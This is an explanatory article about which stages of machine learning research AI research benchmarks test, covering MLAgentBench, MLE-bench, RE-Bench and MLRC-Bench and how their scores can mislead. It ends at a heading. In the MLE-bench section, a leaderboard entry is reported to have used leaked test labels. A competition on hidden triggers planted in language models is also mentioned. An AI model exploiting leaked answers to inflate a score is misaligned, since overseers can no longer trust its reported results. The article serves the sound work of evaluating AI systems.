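# Which stages of machine learning research do AI research benchmarks test?

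## The stages of a machine learning research project and how a benchmark can test them

AI research benchmarks are standardised tests of how well AI systems do machine learning research. Each one gives a system a task like those researchers do, such as making an image classifier more accurate or rebuilding the experiments in a published paper, and grades the result. MLAgentBench, from 2023, was one of the earliest. MLE-bench, RE-Bench, PaperBench and MLRC-Bench followed over the next two years, and their successors appeared in 2025 and 2026. AI companies, forecasters and governments watch the scores because systems that could do AI research unaided might speed up AI progress.

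Research involves several kinds of work, and choosing a good question takes different skills from debugging a training script. A benchmark can test one and not the other, so its score is hard to interpret without knowing which parts of the work the system did and which parts the benchmark's designers did for it.

### The parts of a benchmark

Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, describes a benchmark as a set of reusable problems with a straightforward procedure for scoring the results. A benchmark for research agents has four parts. The task is the written assignment and any data, code or papers that come with it. The environment is the computer the agent works on, with its files, processors, time limit and (sometimes) internet access. The agent is a language model that acts over many steps, running code and using tools; the software around the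 model is called its scaffold. The scorer is the procedure that grades a submission.

In a typical run, the agent reads the task, then issues commands and reads their output until it submits something or runs out of time. The scorer then grades the submission, usually without checking how the agent produced it.

Some scorers are short programs that compare predictions with hidden answers. When the submission is a paper or code, the designers may write a rubric, a list of criteria that are often weighted. Human experts or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another system's output) then use the rubric to grade the submission. Many benchmarks also include a baseline, the starting solution that the scorer compares with the agent's result.

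Well-specified tasks, whose goal, materials and measure of success are fixed before the agent starts, are the simplest to score. But in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give the restriction to easily graded tasks as one reason AI systems do better on benchmarks than in real jobs.

### Eight stages, followed through an invented project

Suppose a researcher trains small language models on a few processors and wants better models without buying more hardware. The project and all its numbers are fictional.

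Her work begins with *problem selection*, which means choosing a question worth working on. She could study cleaner data or more efficient arithmetic, but she chooses the order in which a model reads its training text, because changing it adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

*Problem framing* turns this broad concern into a question that evidence can settle, with a measure of success. Hers becomes: for a model with 50 million parameters and a fixed amount of text, can a different reading order lower the loss on text the model has never read? (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.)

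*Method ideation* means proposing a technique or hypothesis for a problem that has already been framed. She proposes sorting the text from easy to hard, using an even smaller model's prediction errors to measure difficulty.

The next stage is *experiment design*, choosing what to compare and under which conditions. She will train on easy-first, hard-first and shuffled text, five times each from different random starting points. For each order, she will run the same search for a good learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model.

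*Implementation* is writing and debugging the code. *Execution* is running it. In this stage, the researcher launches fifteen training runs, watches them, and restarts two that crash.

In *analysis* she works out what the results mean. The average loss is 3.42 for easy-first text and 3.45 for shuffled text, but runs of the same kind differ by about 0.05, so the gap could easily be luck. In *reporting* she writes a four-page note, with the code attached, and states that sorting showed no clear benefit at this size.

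Research is less tidy than this account suggests. Suppose the researcher notices during analysis that the easy texts are mostly short. She has then been testing length as much as difficulty, so she has to go back and design a comparison that holds length constant, write new code, and run new experiments before she can report anything.

### Where the stages come from

These eight stages are a working list drawn from two attempts to describe AI researchers' daily work. No single source gives this list.

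For the older one, Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for an hour each. Their descriptions fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communication, and studying other work. The first four form a loop, and researchers move back and forth between them. Someone who gets a strange result while testing an idea starts a smaller loop of hypotheses and experiments to explain it, and sometimes the explanation changes the larger project.

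Owen's heading "designing experiments" covers writing prototype code, making existing code faster, and debugging, all of which count as implementation in the eight-stage list. Owen puts the planning of experiments under "creating hypotheses" instead, and divides that heading into high-level planning (research directions, conceptual thinking) and detailed planning (turning a direction into particular experiments). This division partly matched the one between senior advisers and their juniors, so people already pass work between the two levels of planning.

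Six of the eight interviewees stressed the importance of planning and hypothesis creation, although judging by their descriptions, these take little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging take far more. Weighting the stages by hours would therefore give almost no weight to the beginning of a project, even though one interviewee described the choice of topic as "such high leverage". The sample is small, and the interviewees' jobs shaped their answers. Those who ran small experiments hardly mentioned running them as separate work, whereas those who worked on large training runs found running them a serious challenge.

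The newer attempt is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), modelled on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks and skills. O\*NET's own entry for computer scientists is too vague to use here; one of its tasks is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". The new taxonomy has over sixty tasks in six phases (Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate), each with its own inputs and outputs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work of the company's own coding agents by the same phases. In its summary, Decide covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. Design covers research ideas and engineering specifications.

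The table matches the eight stages to both schemes. The matching is an interpretation, since neither source makes it.

| Stage | Epoch AI's phase (2026) | Owen's area of work (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Decide | Creating hypotheses: high-level planning |
| Problem framing | Between Decide and Design | Creating hypotheses: high-level and detailed planning |
| Method ideation | Design | Creating hypotheses: high-level and detailed planning |
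| Experiment design | Design | Creating hypotheses: detailed planning |
| Implementation | Build | Designing experiments |
| Execution | Run | Running experiments |
| Analysis | Analyze | Analysing results |
| Reporting | Communicate | Communication |

The match is inexact in places. Epoch AI's taxonomy describes a whole company, so Run includes maintaining large computing clusters and keeping models available to customers, as well as monitoring training and evaluation runs. Only the monitoring has much to do with a single research project. Reading other people's work has no row of its own. It contributes to the early stages, though Owen's interviewees saw it as distinct from creating hypotheses.

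The taxonomy splits the beginning of a project into four stages, where Epoch AI has two phases. One reason is its rule for splitting tasks. It divides a task whenever AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times, and it divides work that takes "taste" more finely because people disagree about how well AI will do it. Selection and framing look like such a case, since a researcher can be good at one without being good at the other. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, treats them as separate bottlenecks in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. One is deciding which directions matter, and the other is turning vague concerns into precise, tractable questions.

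Other papers divide research differently. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) also uses six stages, but it starts with literature review, includes problem formulation in idea generation, and has two stages for writing and none for analysis. The MLRC-Bench paper compares benchmarks by four stages. Any such list simplifies research, and one based on how humans work may also become outdated. Epoch AI concedes that future systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble today's research at all.

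Epoch AI's taxonomy also rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is an occasional convenience, and at 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, with a person supervising, and at 5, it works end to end with little or no human involvement. The ratings are the authors' own judgement, which they call "quite subjective", and Epoch AI notes that posts in this series do not necessarily represent the views of Epoch AI as a whole.

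These numbers describe AI at work in laboratories, and a task could be rated 4 on this scale even if no benchmark tests it. According to the taxonomy, however, a list of tasks helps in interpreting benchmarks. When a benchmark score rises, readers can use the list to check which parts of the job the improvement covers. Without one, forecasters risk extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure.

### Four marks for what a benchmark does with each stage

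Four marks describe how a benchmark treats a stage. A stage is *supplied* if the benchmark gives the agent its finished output. It is *exercised* if the agent must carry it out but its quality is measured only through the final score. It is *scored* if its output is graded separately. It is *absent* if the benchmark neither supplies it nor requires it. The benchmark papers do not use these marks, so assigning them requires interpreting each paper's description, and some cases are open to dispute.

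Marking what a benchmark supplies helps show which abilities its score is evidence for. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) argues that if a benchmark provides the selected sources for a piece of work, its score is weaker evidence that a system can find relevant sources. Fixing the form of the output in advance has a similar effect. The paper's example is SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems on the code-hosting site GitHub. SWE-bench gives an agent a description of the problem and a copy of the code, and the agent's patch has to pass a set of tests. A high score supports the claim that the agent can write patches that pass such tests, but it doesn't show whether the agent could clarify what users wanted.

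Their paper is about office and professional work in general, but its reasoning also applies to machine learning research. They accept that simplifying a task is legitimate, as long as people take the simplification into account when they interpret the score.

An agent's training data can also supply a stage of the research. One of Owen's interviewees pointed out that a "well-defined" experiment might mean one with proper documentation, or one with relevant examples in the model's training data. The second case can overlap with contamination, where the training data contains the answer to a test. If an agent remembers the winning method and doesn't have to invent it, the training data has in effect supplied the method ideation, even though the task description contains no hint of a method.

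### The same project as two benchmark tasks

The invented project can be turned into a benchmark task. In one version, the designers give the agent the 50-million-parameter model, a working training script, a fixed body of text and eight hours on one processor, and ask it to get the loss on hidden test text as low as possible. The unmodified script reaches a loss of 3.45, and the agent's score is its improvement on that baseline.

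In the other version, the agent receives a topic, "training small language models on a small budget", a processor, and a week to produce a paper with code. Judges grade the paper with a six-item rubric: whether the question was worth asking, whether it was precise enough to answer, whether the method was promising, whether the experiments could answer the question, whether the conclusions follow from the results, and whether the write-up is clear and complete.

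| Stage | Data and metric given | Only a topic given |
|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Scored, within the topic |
| Problem framing | Supplied | Scored |
| Method ideation | Exercised | Scored |
| Experiment design | Exercised | Scored |
| Implementation | Exercised | Exercised |
| Execution | Exercised | Exercised |
| Analysis | Exercised | Scored |
| Reporting | Absent | Scored |

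When a benchmark supplies the data and the metric, it grades only the trained model and doesn't score any stage separately. Five stages contribute to that grade, but nobody can tell from it how much each contributed. The benchmark's designers chose the question and how to measure it before the agent started. They could hardly have skipped those stages, since later work needs a question to start from. Reporting comes last, so they could leave it out without affecting the other stages.

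The two columns differ for two reasons. Removing the dataset and the metric forces the agent to choose and frame a question, and the judges use the rubric to grade those choices separately. If they gave the paper only a single overall mark, every "scored" in the right-hand column would become "exercised", although the agent's work would be the same. Even with the rubric, problem selection is tested only in part, because somebody else picked the topic.

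### Why "exercised" and "scored" must stay apart

A benchmark can exercise a stage of research without testing it. For example, an agent that has to design experiments may get a good result even if it designed them poorly.

Two hypothetical agents attempt the version that supplies the data and metric. The first sorts the text from easy to hard and raises the learning rate in the same runs, and the loss falls from 3.45 to 3.30. The whole gain comes from the learning rate, but the agent can't know this because it changed two things at once, and it credits the sorting in its notes. The second agent compares sorted with shuffled text under equal conditions, correctly concludes that sorting makes no clear difference, and submits the starting model, with its loss of 3.45. The scorer records an improvement of 0.15 for the first agent and none for the second, although the second ran the more careful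 experiment.

The score is defensible if all anyone wants is a model with a lower loss, since the careless agent did deliver one. But people mostly use research results for the finding as well, for example by sorting the text for a run a thousand times larger because sorting appeared to work. The agent's finding is unreliable for that purpose because its experiment was badly designed.

Low scores are also ambiguous. One researcher in Owen's interviews imagined asking an agent to implement a method from a paper and being told that the attempt had failed. That result alone would not show whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake. Hua and colleagues write more generally that an overall score on a long agent task may not show which activities the task required or which of them caused the success or failure.

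The obvious remedy is to grade stages separately. The same interviewee proposed splitting the job of implementing a new attention mechanism (a component of language models) into perhaps fifteen steps, so that an agent could get credit for choosing sensible settings even if its code had failed earlier. Owen recommends developing tests with stage-by-stage grading, partly because they would show progress on projects that agents could not yet finish, but says they are difficult to design. Some of the eight stages are harder to grade than others. A program can check in seconds whether code runs, but there is no answer key for whether a question was worth asking, so a grade for problem selection depends on the opinion of a human or AI judge.

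## MLAgentBench and MLE-bench: improving a given score on given data

MLAgentBench and MLE-bench test only work that a program can grade. Both give the agent data and a metric, as in the first version of the invented project, and the agent has to build a model that scores well on that metric.

### MLAgentBench

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) start from a broad idea of research, in which an agent would form hypotheses and test them. They then narrow it to machine learning engineering, where the agent gets data and written instructions and has to produce a model that performs well. They argue that such an agent would already be useful "simply for automating the engineering portion of ML research".

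The first version of MLAgentBench lists fifteen tasks. In two of them, the agent writes research tools, such as a program that produces bibliography entries, and there is no numerical score. The conference paper, Huang, Vora and colleagues' *MLAgentBench* (2024), lists thirteen tasks. Some use old, familiar datasets such as CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures to classify. Others come from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, or from open research problems such as BabyLM, which involves training a language model on about ten million words. In a few, the agent has to make existing code run faster rather than improve accuracy.

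In the CIFAR-10 task, the agent starts with a folder containing the images and a script that trains a simple image classifier, and it has to improve the classifier. It can read, write, copy and edit files, undo an edit, and run any Python script. The scaffold adds a few compound actions, such as having a second language model summarise a long file. According to the *MLAgentBench* repository, the evaluation script is in a separate folder that the agent can't see. A run ends when the agent submits its answer or reaches a limit on time or actions. In the 2023 experiments, the limit was 50 actions for agents using Claude and 30 for those using GPT-4, which cost more to run.

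A run succeeds if the final result beats the average performance of the starter code by more than 10%. The best agent in the conference paper used Claude 3 Opus and succeeded in 37.5% of runs, averaged over the tasks. Its success rate ranged from 100% on well-established datasets to 0% on some recent Kaggle contests, which may have appeared after the model's training. Contamination could explain part of that gap, but the older tasks may also be easier.

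The starter code usually contains a working baseline, so the agent begins with a finished experiment. Some task descriptions also include a method. The task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, for example, comes with an instruction to fine-tune BERT, an older language model, so the agent has little need to come up with a method itself.

Huang and colleagues also recorded every action the agents took and had people check the records for mistakes, such as getting stuck on debugging. They used people because grading by a language model was unreliable, and they found this review more helpful for developing agents than a single score. It is the closest either suite comes to grading stages separately, but its findings don't affect the success rate.

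### How OpenAI chose 75 competitions

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI built *MLE-bench*, a larger and harder suite made entirely from Kaggle competitions. In these competitions, teams train models on a published dataset and submit predictions. Kaggle ranks the teams on a metric the organisers fixed in advance, and the top teams win bronze, silver or gold medals.

MLE-bench started with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions and excluded those organised by community members, which Kaggle checks less carefully. The remaining 586 were screened by hand, and at least two machine learning engineers approved each of the 75 that were kept. A competition qualified only if its description left no important ambiguity, its metric could run on a local computer, and its answer fitted into a CSV file (a table in plain text). The training and test data also had to come from the same distribution,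 so that MLE-bench could use a new test set where Kaggle had never released the original.

These filters make the tasks gradable and comparable, but they also exclude any competition in which working out the question would be part of the job. MLE-bench estimates that an experienced engineer would need under two hours to produce a sensible solution for 22 of the tasks, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15, excluding model training time. The tasks come with no starter code.

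### One competition, from description to medal

One of the 22 easier tasks is "Detecting Insults in Social Commentary". The agent first reads general instructions to train a model, run it on the test data, save the predictions, and get the best score possible. It is not allowed to label the test comments itself or look up other people's solutions. It then opens a file with the text of the competition's web page and finds 3,947 labelled comments to train on and 2,235 test comments to classify.

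The metric is AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen insult a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless comment. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

The agent has 24 hours and a machine with one graphics processor. It must decide how to represent the comments, what kind of classifier to train, and how to compare attempts. A tool checks whether the CSV file is valid but gives no score, so the agent has to hold back some labelled comments and test its models on those. If the agent runs in AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle competitions, the language model drafts several complete scripts, repairs those that crash and tries to improve the promising ones. AIDE then picks the attempt that looks best.

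The grader then calculates the AUC on the hidden labels and ranks the submission among the human entries. Medal thresholds depend on the number of teams. For contests with fewer than 100 teams, gold goes to the top 10%, silver to the top 20% and bronze to the top 40%. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) reports that 50 teams took part in this contest and that the fifth-placed team, the last to earn gold, had an AUC of 0.83321. A submission with an AUC of 0.84 would therefore win gold. Silver extends to tenth place and bronze to twentieth.

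In contests with at least 1,000 teams, a bronze medal requires a place in the top 10%. MLE-bench's headline score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal.

Tasks in such a suite can also become unavailable. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) reports that Kaggle has permanently closed the insults contest and one other contest in the suite, and that the official data downloads are gone.

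### From 16.9% to 78.2%

In October 2024, the best combination of model and scaffold was OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE, which won medals in 16.9% of competitions. With eight attempts at each competition, it won at least one medal in 34.1%. The older GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions in AIDE but only 0.8% in MLAB, the MLAgentBench agent that *MLRC-Bench* (2025) reused.

Many of those early failures had little to do with research. GPT-4o in AIDE produced a valid submission in 54.9% of runs, and o1-preview in 82.8%. Agents ran commands that used up the machine's memory or disk space. Agents in the other two scaffolds also sometimes quit within minutes, even though they had a whole day.

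Scores then rose quickly. The public leaderboard in the *MLE-bench* repository, with entries up to February 2026, has a top score of 77.8%, but that agent's developers acknowledged that it used leaked test labels. The best entries not flagged for using leaked labels scored 61.3%. Several competitions contain such leaks. In one, about requests for free pizza, a field in the data reveals whether the request succeeded. The maintainers plan to fix the faulty tasks in a second version and have left the first unchanged so that old and new entries remain comparable.

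In August *ScienceFlow* (2026) reported 70.2% over three 24-hour runs, winning a medal at least once in 54 of the 75 competitions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize MLE Agents*, reached 78.2% in October with six hours per competition. Two agents take turns in a shared folder, each running a handful of experiments before the other takes over with a cleared memory. In November Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, reported 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48. The second figure is lower than the October result, although they call it the highest reported on the complete benchmark.

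Better models account for much of the rise. Li and colleagues compared two successive versions of a DeepSeek model in DeepSeek's general-purpose scaffold on a subset of 16 competitions, and the medal rate rose from 16.7% to 77.1%. Two of three specialised scaffolds beat the general one with the older model, but all three did worse than it with the newer model, even though they had two to four times as much time. Specialised scaffolds can still help a little. On the 22 easier competitions, *MLExpert* (2026) reports 68.2% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and 72.7% in a specialised scaffold.

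### Medals as a measure

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-scored released runs from eight agent benchmarks. It found that much of the apparent saturation comes from reducing each run to a pass or a fail, and that the tasks still leave agents room to improve. A medal rate near 80% therefore may not mean that MLE-bench will soon be unable to separate the best agents.

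A pass/fail verdict is sometimes too coarse. On SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software test SWE-bench, the scores of neighbouring agents in the top ten typically differ by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's accepted patches, and that share varies between agents by about 2 points, far more than the gaps in the ranking.

Pass/fail scoring also has a ceiling, because a run that greatly exceeds the pass mark counts the same as one that just reaches it. ALE-Bench, a set of 40 optimisation contests, normally uses contest scores, which divide its top ten models into three statistically distinct groups. When Dong and colleagues recorded only whether each of the same runs beat the median human, all ten models fell into one group. Requiring runs to match the contest winner separated the newest models again, but 89% of the earlier models then scored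 zero on every task.

MLE-bench was an exception. Medals split its top ten models into four groups, while a graded score split them into three. The graded score gave 0 for matching the median human, 1 for reaching the gold threshold, and up to 3 for going beyond it. It made the leaders harder to tell apart because some Kaggle metrics take extreme values that outweigh the rest. Only 10.8% of the runs beat the gold threshold, so there was little information above it to capture, though that could change as agents improve.

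Medals have other faults. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a contest to spot cacti in aerial photographs in which 150 teams share a perfect AUC of 1.0, so a submission with 0.99996 wins no medal. Agents can also rank differently by medals than by average position. Over 17 tasks, the plain AIDE agent won gold twice as often as a modified one (11.8% against 5.9%), but the modified agent's average position among the human entries was 10.4 percentile points higher.

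Percentiles or graded credit may therefore rank agents more fairly on some tasks, but the grader would still score only a table of predictions.

### The marks for each stage

The marks in this table are an interpretation of the two suites' task descriptions and grading rules.

| Stage | MLAgentBench | MLE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Supplied | Supplied |
| Problem framing | Supplied | Supplied |
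| Method ideation | Exercised, but partly supplied in some tasks | Exercised, mainly as a choice among known techniques |
| Experiment design | Exercised | Exercised |
| Implementation | Exercised, usually starting from a baseline | Exercised from scratch |
| Execution | Exercised | Exercised |
| Analysis | Exercised | Exercised |
| Reporting | Absent | Absent |

The first two rows are hardly in dispute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they selected competitions with clear problem statements, clean datasets and clear metrics. They write that real AI research and development may start without a clearly stated problem, and that researchers then have to work out which data and metrics to use.

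Experiment design and analysis count as exercised because the agent has to test its own attempts and decide what to try next. Poor choices can lose the agent medals. When MLE-bench gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition and graded its best attempt every hour, the number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE had replaced a good attempt with a worse one. But the agent gets no grade for how it compares its attempts. As for reporting, Chen and colleagues' system writes research notes for every task, but these don't affect its score.

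Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of the wider field in *FML-bench*. They argue that existing benchmarks treat research as engineering and grade mainly final performance and computing cost, so they overlook how the agent did the research.

### How much ideation and planning a medal takes

These marks arguably understate what MLE-bench tests, because a competition that would take an experienced engineer more than ten hours can't be won by writing a standard script. A good entrant has to find out why a model is failing and plan experiments accordingly.

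*Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) splits the work between one agent that writes code and another that suggests strategies. The pair did significantly better on MLE-bench than the coding agent alone. The coding agent mostly requested suggestions after it had a first working submission, when the remaining difficulty was finding something better to try.

Chen and colleagues' agent follows ordinary scientific practice more closely. It keeps a list of problems that may be holding back performance, with possible remedies and a confidence level for each. It changes one thing at a time wherever it can, and raises or lowers its confidence after each experiment. On difficult tasks it reached medal level within five experiments, whereas an earlier agent, MARS, typically tried more than 70 versions of its code without consistently doing as well, so careful experiment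 design can evidently help an agent win medals.

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of ideation on MLE-bench. The researchers analysed 11,000 runs by agents built on six language models. Each agent begins a task by drafting up to five solutions, and the researchers recorded which type of model each draft proposed, such as a decision tree or a neural network for images. They measured diversity by Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of drafts that propose each type. The entropy is 0 if an agent always proposes the same type and 2 if it spreads its drafts evenly over four types.

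Agents with more varied drafts tended to win more medals. The three stronger language models averaged 3.5 different types in their first five drafts, and the three weaker ones averaged 2.8. Stronger models might win more medals because they are better at everything, so an experiment changed the instructions given to agents using DeepSeek R1 to make their drafts for each task similar. On the 22 easier competitions, the medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points in one scaffold and 8.4 in another.

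This shows that the choice of ideas affects the score, but much of the effect came from trouble with implementation. In two competitions on converting written text to its spoken form, the low-diversity agents kept trying to use a language model called T5 and ran out of time. The ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other drafts to fall back on. By the authors' estimate, these two competitions account for around half of the lost medals. Variety helped partly by making an agent more likely to try something it could get to work.

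The study also measures ideation narrowly. It counts a draft as different if it uses a different known type of model, and an original method would not count for more. This matches the benchmark, which doesn't require entries to be new. Chan and colleagues observed that agents did well on competitions that well-known approaches can solve. They describe some tasks as open research problems, so an agent might occasionally need to invent something, but it would earn the same medal as one that combined standard techniques.

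An agent may also have read about the winning approach during training. Chan and colleagues checked for this and found no correlation between GPT-4o's results on a competition and its familiarity with the competition page and the most popular discussion posts. When they rewrote all the descriptions to disguise their origin, GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed (8.5% before and 8.4% after). These results are reassuring for GPT-4o, but they don't cover later models, and Chan and colleagues accept that reuse of a general strategy is hard to detect. Audran-Reiss and colleagues found that their agents could beat the best human entry in some older contests, including the one on insults, while most agents won no medals in contests from after 2022. Memory could explain this pattern, but so could the weaker tools available to human entrants in the older contests.

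Strong entries can involve planning, so "exercised" is the correct mark for ideation and experiment design. But a high medal rate is not necessarily evidence of good planning. Chen and colleagues' agent, which tests explicit hypotheses, reached 76.0%, while Li and colleagues' pair of agents, which is not required to follow such a procedure, reached 78.2% in an eighth of the time. The two systems use different language models, so the comparison can't show which approach is better. Nor does either medal rate distinguish a tested explanation from a change that happened to work.

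## RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench: finding a better method for a given goal

An agent can win an MLE-bench medal by combining standard techniques. RE-Bench and MLRC-Bench come closer to research. RE-Bench takes its problems from research engineering, MLRC-Bench takes them from competitions at scientific conferences, and both compare the agent with experts who worked on the same problems. The agent still doesn't choose the problem or the measure of success, but it has to find a better method than the one it starts with.

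### RE-Bench: seven open-ended engineering tasks

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, released RE-Bench (the Research Engineering Benchmark) in 2024. Some forecasts of automated AI research start from its scores. Each of its seven tasks takes a skilled person several hours, and six concern language models. In one task, the agent must fit a scaling law, a formula that uses experiments on small models to predict how well larger ones will do. In another, it must speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. In a third, it must fine-tune GPT-2, an old language model, to answer questions.

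In RE-Bench's "Optimize LLM Foundry" task, the agent starts with a script that fine-tunes a language model in 300 seconds and has to reduce the script's running time. A human expert's reference solution takes 94 seconds. The task is open-ended because it has no correct answer, and an agent that reaches 94 seconds can keep trying to make the script faster. The task is still well specified, because METR set the goal and how to measure it.

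Human experts attempted the same tasks. They had eight hours each and were told to get the highest score they could, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which METR reused the results. The experts were allowed AI tools, so their scores may be higher than they would have been unaided. METR also converted the open-ended scores there into a pass mark for each of six tasks. An agent passes if it matches the average score of the people who spent between seven and nine hours on the task.

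### How time budgets affect the comparison with humans

An agent can divide its time budget into many attempts at the same task, start each with no memory of the others, and submit only the best result, which a person usually can't do. A comparison between agents and experts therefore holds only for a particular time budget and way of dividing it. For this reason, RE-Bench reports scores as curves over time, as Zou and colleagues note.

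Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) follows METR's method for a budget of 32 hours per task, the equivalent of four human sessions, split into sixteen two-hour attempts. Google DeepMind ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew random samples of sixteen, and recorded the highest score in each sample. This estimates how well the best of sixteen attempts would do and how much that result depends on luck.

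Scoring an agent by its best attempt rewards agents that only occasionally do well. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a large speed-up in each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of sixteen succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The agent's best score from sixteen attempts will therefore usually be far higher than its typical score, even though its skill hasn't changed.

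This is a reasonable way to measure what a company could get by running many copies of an agent, provided that a program can pick out the best result. That isn't possible on the scaling-law task, where the agent doesn't see its score and can't tell which attempt went best, so Google DeepMind uses the average instead of the maximum. Much ordinary research is similar. A researcher with sixteen conflicting results has to work out which to believe as part of the analysis. In the other tasks, the scorer does some of this analysis for the agent.

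### What recent models score on RE-Bench

Google DeepMind scales scores so that a human-written reference solution gets 1. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an average of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which spends longer on reasoning. On Optimize LLM Foundry, the newer model cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, half the reference solution's time. In November 2025, Google DeepMind left out two tasks that need internet access, and if it did so again, the average doesn't cover the whole suite.

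A normalised score also depends on the scale. Google DeepMind describes the 47-second script as scoring double the human baseline, which fits the ratio of the running times, since the human expert's script took 94 seconds. But the agent saved 253 seconds and the expert saved 206, so a score based on seconds saved would be 1.23. An average of 1.27 therefore does not mean "27% better than a human researcher".

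Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page uses METR's published run logs to compile how often each model reached METR's pass marks. GPT-4o never passed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 3% of the time, o3 19%, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. Newer models can hardly improve on 97%, so the pass rate is no longer useful for comparing the best agents, although the uncapped scores can still rise.

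Gemini 3 Pro has a pass rate of only 35% in those logs, although its average in Google DeepMind's tests slightly exceeds the human reference. The two results are compatible because the pass rate measures how often a run reaches a fixed standard, while Google DeepMind's average mostly reflects the best of sixteen attempts on a selection of the tasks, which can be excellent even if most attempts fail.

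Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench to check whether a model is approaching a level at which it could do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost. It also sets a lower alert level, which neither Gemini model reached, even with averages above 1. Google DeepMind explains that RE-Bench covers a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model with a low score is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. But a model could do very well on these tasks and still be unable to do the rest of the job. In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) model card gave a similar reason for its verdict on that low-cost model, which can complete individual coding tasks but needs human help to link them into a whole research workflow.

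### MLRC-Bench: seven conference competitions

*MLRC-Bench* is designed to use tasks that call for new methods but can still be scored by a program. Its tasks come from seven competitions held at machine learning conferences and workshops between 2022 and 2024. In one, the goal is to find a way to merge several specialised language models into a single general one. Another is about machine unlearning, or making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The others cover hidden triggers planted in language models, actions in video, rainfall, product recommendations, and learning to classify images from very few examples.

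A competition had to meet three conditions. It had to require real innovation in method, which excluded problems that a brute-force search over settings could solve. It could not be solvable just by applying a standard algorithm to the new data. Its starter code, data and evaluation procedure had to be public.

The agent receives a description of the problem and a folder adapted from the competition's starter kit, which contains a simple baseline method, scripts for training and evaluation, and the data. A single command runs any method and prints its score. The agent may edit only the "methods" directory, which holds the code for the method. It can read the evaluation scripts but not change them, and it can't see the test data. Each task also limits running time (to between half an hour and three and a half hours) and GPU memory, so an agent can't win just by using a bigger model.

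The agent tests its methods on a development set as it works, and MLRC-Bench saves a copy of the code after each change. When the agent finishes, MLRC-Bench runs the copy with the best development score once on the hidden test set. On two of the seven tasks, the most successful agent beat the baseline on the development data in at least one attempt but never on the test data, which suggests that it had fitted its method to the examples it could see.

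With the fixed folder, the agent doesn't have to build a data pipeline, find a suitable baseline, or decide how to measure success. A researcher starting from a published paper would often spend days on these tasks. The designers simplified the experiments to focus on developing methods.

### The score, worked through on rainfall prediction

MLRC-Bench measures how much of the distance between the baseline and the best human entry the agent has covered:

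score = (agent − baseline) / (top human − baseline) × 100

The baseline gets 0 and the winning human entry gets 100. An agent that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

In the rainfall task, the agent gets one hour of satellite images of part of Europe and has to predict rain over the following hours at a much finer resolution than the images. The metric is the critical success index, where higher is better. It is the number of correctly predicted rain events divided by the total of correctly predicted events, missed events and false alarms.

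The best agent, a Gemini model in the MLAB scaffold, improved on the baseline's index, *b*, by 91.4%, to 1.914*b*. The top human entry improved on it by 212.0%, to 3.12*b*. The agent's score is therefore (1.914*b* − *b*) / (3.12*b* − *b*) × 100 = 0.914 / 2.12 × 100 = 43.1, which means it covered less than half of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry.

The ranking depends on the scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average percentage improvement over the baseline, at 31.9% to Gemini's 25.0%, but it came last on the normalised score with −5.2, while Gemini led with 9.3. Claude's method for machine unlearning performed 58.6% worse than the baseline. The best human had improved on that baseline by only 61.9%, so Claude's loss became a normalised score of −94.7, which outweighed its good results on other tasks.

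### Results from 2025

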